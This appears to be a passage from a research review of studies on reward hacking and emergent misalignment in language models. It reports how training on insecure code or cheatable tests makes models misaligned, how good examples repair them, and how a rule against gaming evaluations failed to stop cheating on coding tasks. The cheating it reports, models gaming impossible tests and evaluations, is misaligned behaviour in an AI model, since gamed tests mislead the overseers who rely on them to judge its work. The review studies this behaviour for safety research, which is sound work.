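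The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 and only became significantly misaligned later. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the skill, though in two runs it kept less than 90%.

"Safe" here means that the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, which does not show that there was no difference. Three of the seven runs stayed safe until step 28 or later, but the timing varied too much for a developer to pick a stopping point in advance.

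The result still matters for comparing SFT with RL, because two models can perform the trained behavior equally well even when one has trained far longer and generalizes it much more broadly. Countdown-Code used five passes over the demonstrations and EleutherAI used ten, and RL runs usually continue long after a model has found an exploit. Comparing SFT and RL models that cheat equally often in training would not be enough, because the extra training after a model has learned to cheat may change its behavior elsewhere.

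A finding from one study may not hold in another. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment in any model below 200 billion parameters, but in the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment, GPT-OSS 120b became misaligned after SFT on insecure code.

### Does restraint spread the way cheating does?

Good behavior seems to return more easily than bad behavior spreads. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using 120 to 140 good examples. Training on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%.

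Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) mapped this asymmetry in more detail in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned models on bad responses from one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing) at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad sports tutoring than to write a bad medical summary. But training on good examples from almost any combination brought misalignment near zero across all combinations.

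That is encouraging for a developer who wants to repair a model, but it is weak evidence that a new limit would generalize as well. The repaired models had been well behaved before the bad training, so a few examples may only have restored habits that were still there. A model may never have learned to respect a limit on paid requests or on using a kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues also found that training on health advice removed the model's general malice but was less effective than secure code at stopping it from writing insecure code, a specific habit that needed its own examples.

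Askin and colleagues also compared ways of passing misalignment from one model to another through harmless-looking data. Ordinary SFT on the misaligned model's responses passed on less than an on-policy method, in which the student wrote its own responses and the misaligned model scored each token. But the spread was about as strong as with the on-policy method when the student learned from the misaligned model's responses together with the full set of probabilities it gave for each next token. More detailed feedback is therefore a better explanation for the difference than which model wrote the responses. The reward in most RL is far less detailed, since it is a single number for a whole attempt.

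*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) is the closest test of teaching a model not to cheat. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They combined training on documents, SFT on the model's own answers, and RL with a judge that rewarded following the rules, mostly in single-turn exchanges. The resulting models cheated less than the original on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, but about as often on realistic coding tasks with impossible tests.

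The researchers then trained the models with RL in some of the cheatable environments built for the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment. The original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of unseen coding tasks, but only slightly on the text tasks. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat at coding, but they still cheated about half as often as the original on the text tasks.

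In this experiment, restraint and cheating both generalized little beyond the kind of task in which the model learned them. Rewarding the rule again during the coding RL, with questions that made up about a quarter of the training, did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks. Training rewarded the rule in conversation and its opposite in code, and the model learned both. Training on OpenAI's health conversations made a model cheat less on impossible coding tasks, which shows that restraint can generalize further, but that training did not deliberately reward cheating at the same time.

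How learned cheating spreads is a fair indication of which tasks a model treats as related, but it poorly predicts how much restraint the model will show in them. A cheat that works in a new environment passes the test, so continued RL would reinforce it there. Restraint often lowers the score, so any later training without a penalty discourages it. Shen's results are consistent with this, since the penalty reduced unprofitable violations in unfamiliar workflows much more than profitable ones.

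Countdown-Code could support a more direct comparison with little extra work. Khalifa and colleagues already have a model trained on filtered demonstrations and others trained with penalties, and testing the filtered one on HumanEval would show which remedy keeps cheating lower outside the game. Adding demonstrations in which a model fails a puzzle and leaves the test alone would come closer to teaching a limit. The existing filter keeps only solutions that passed, so none of its examples show a model failing without hiding the failure.
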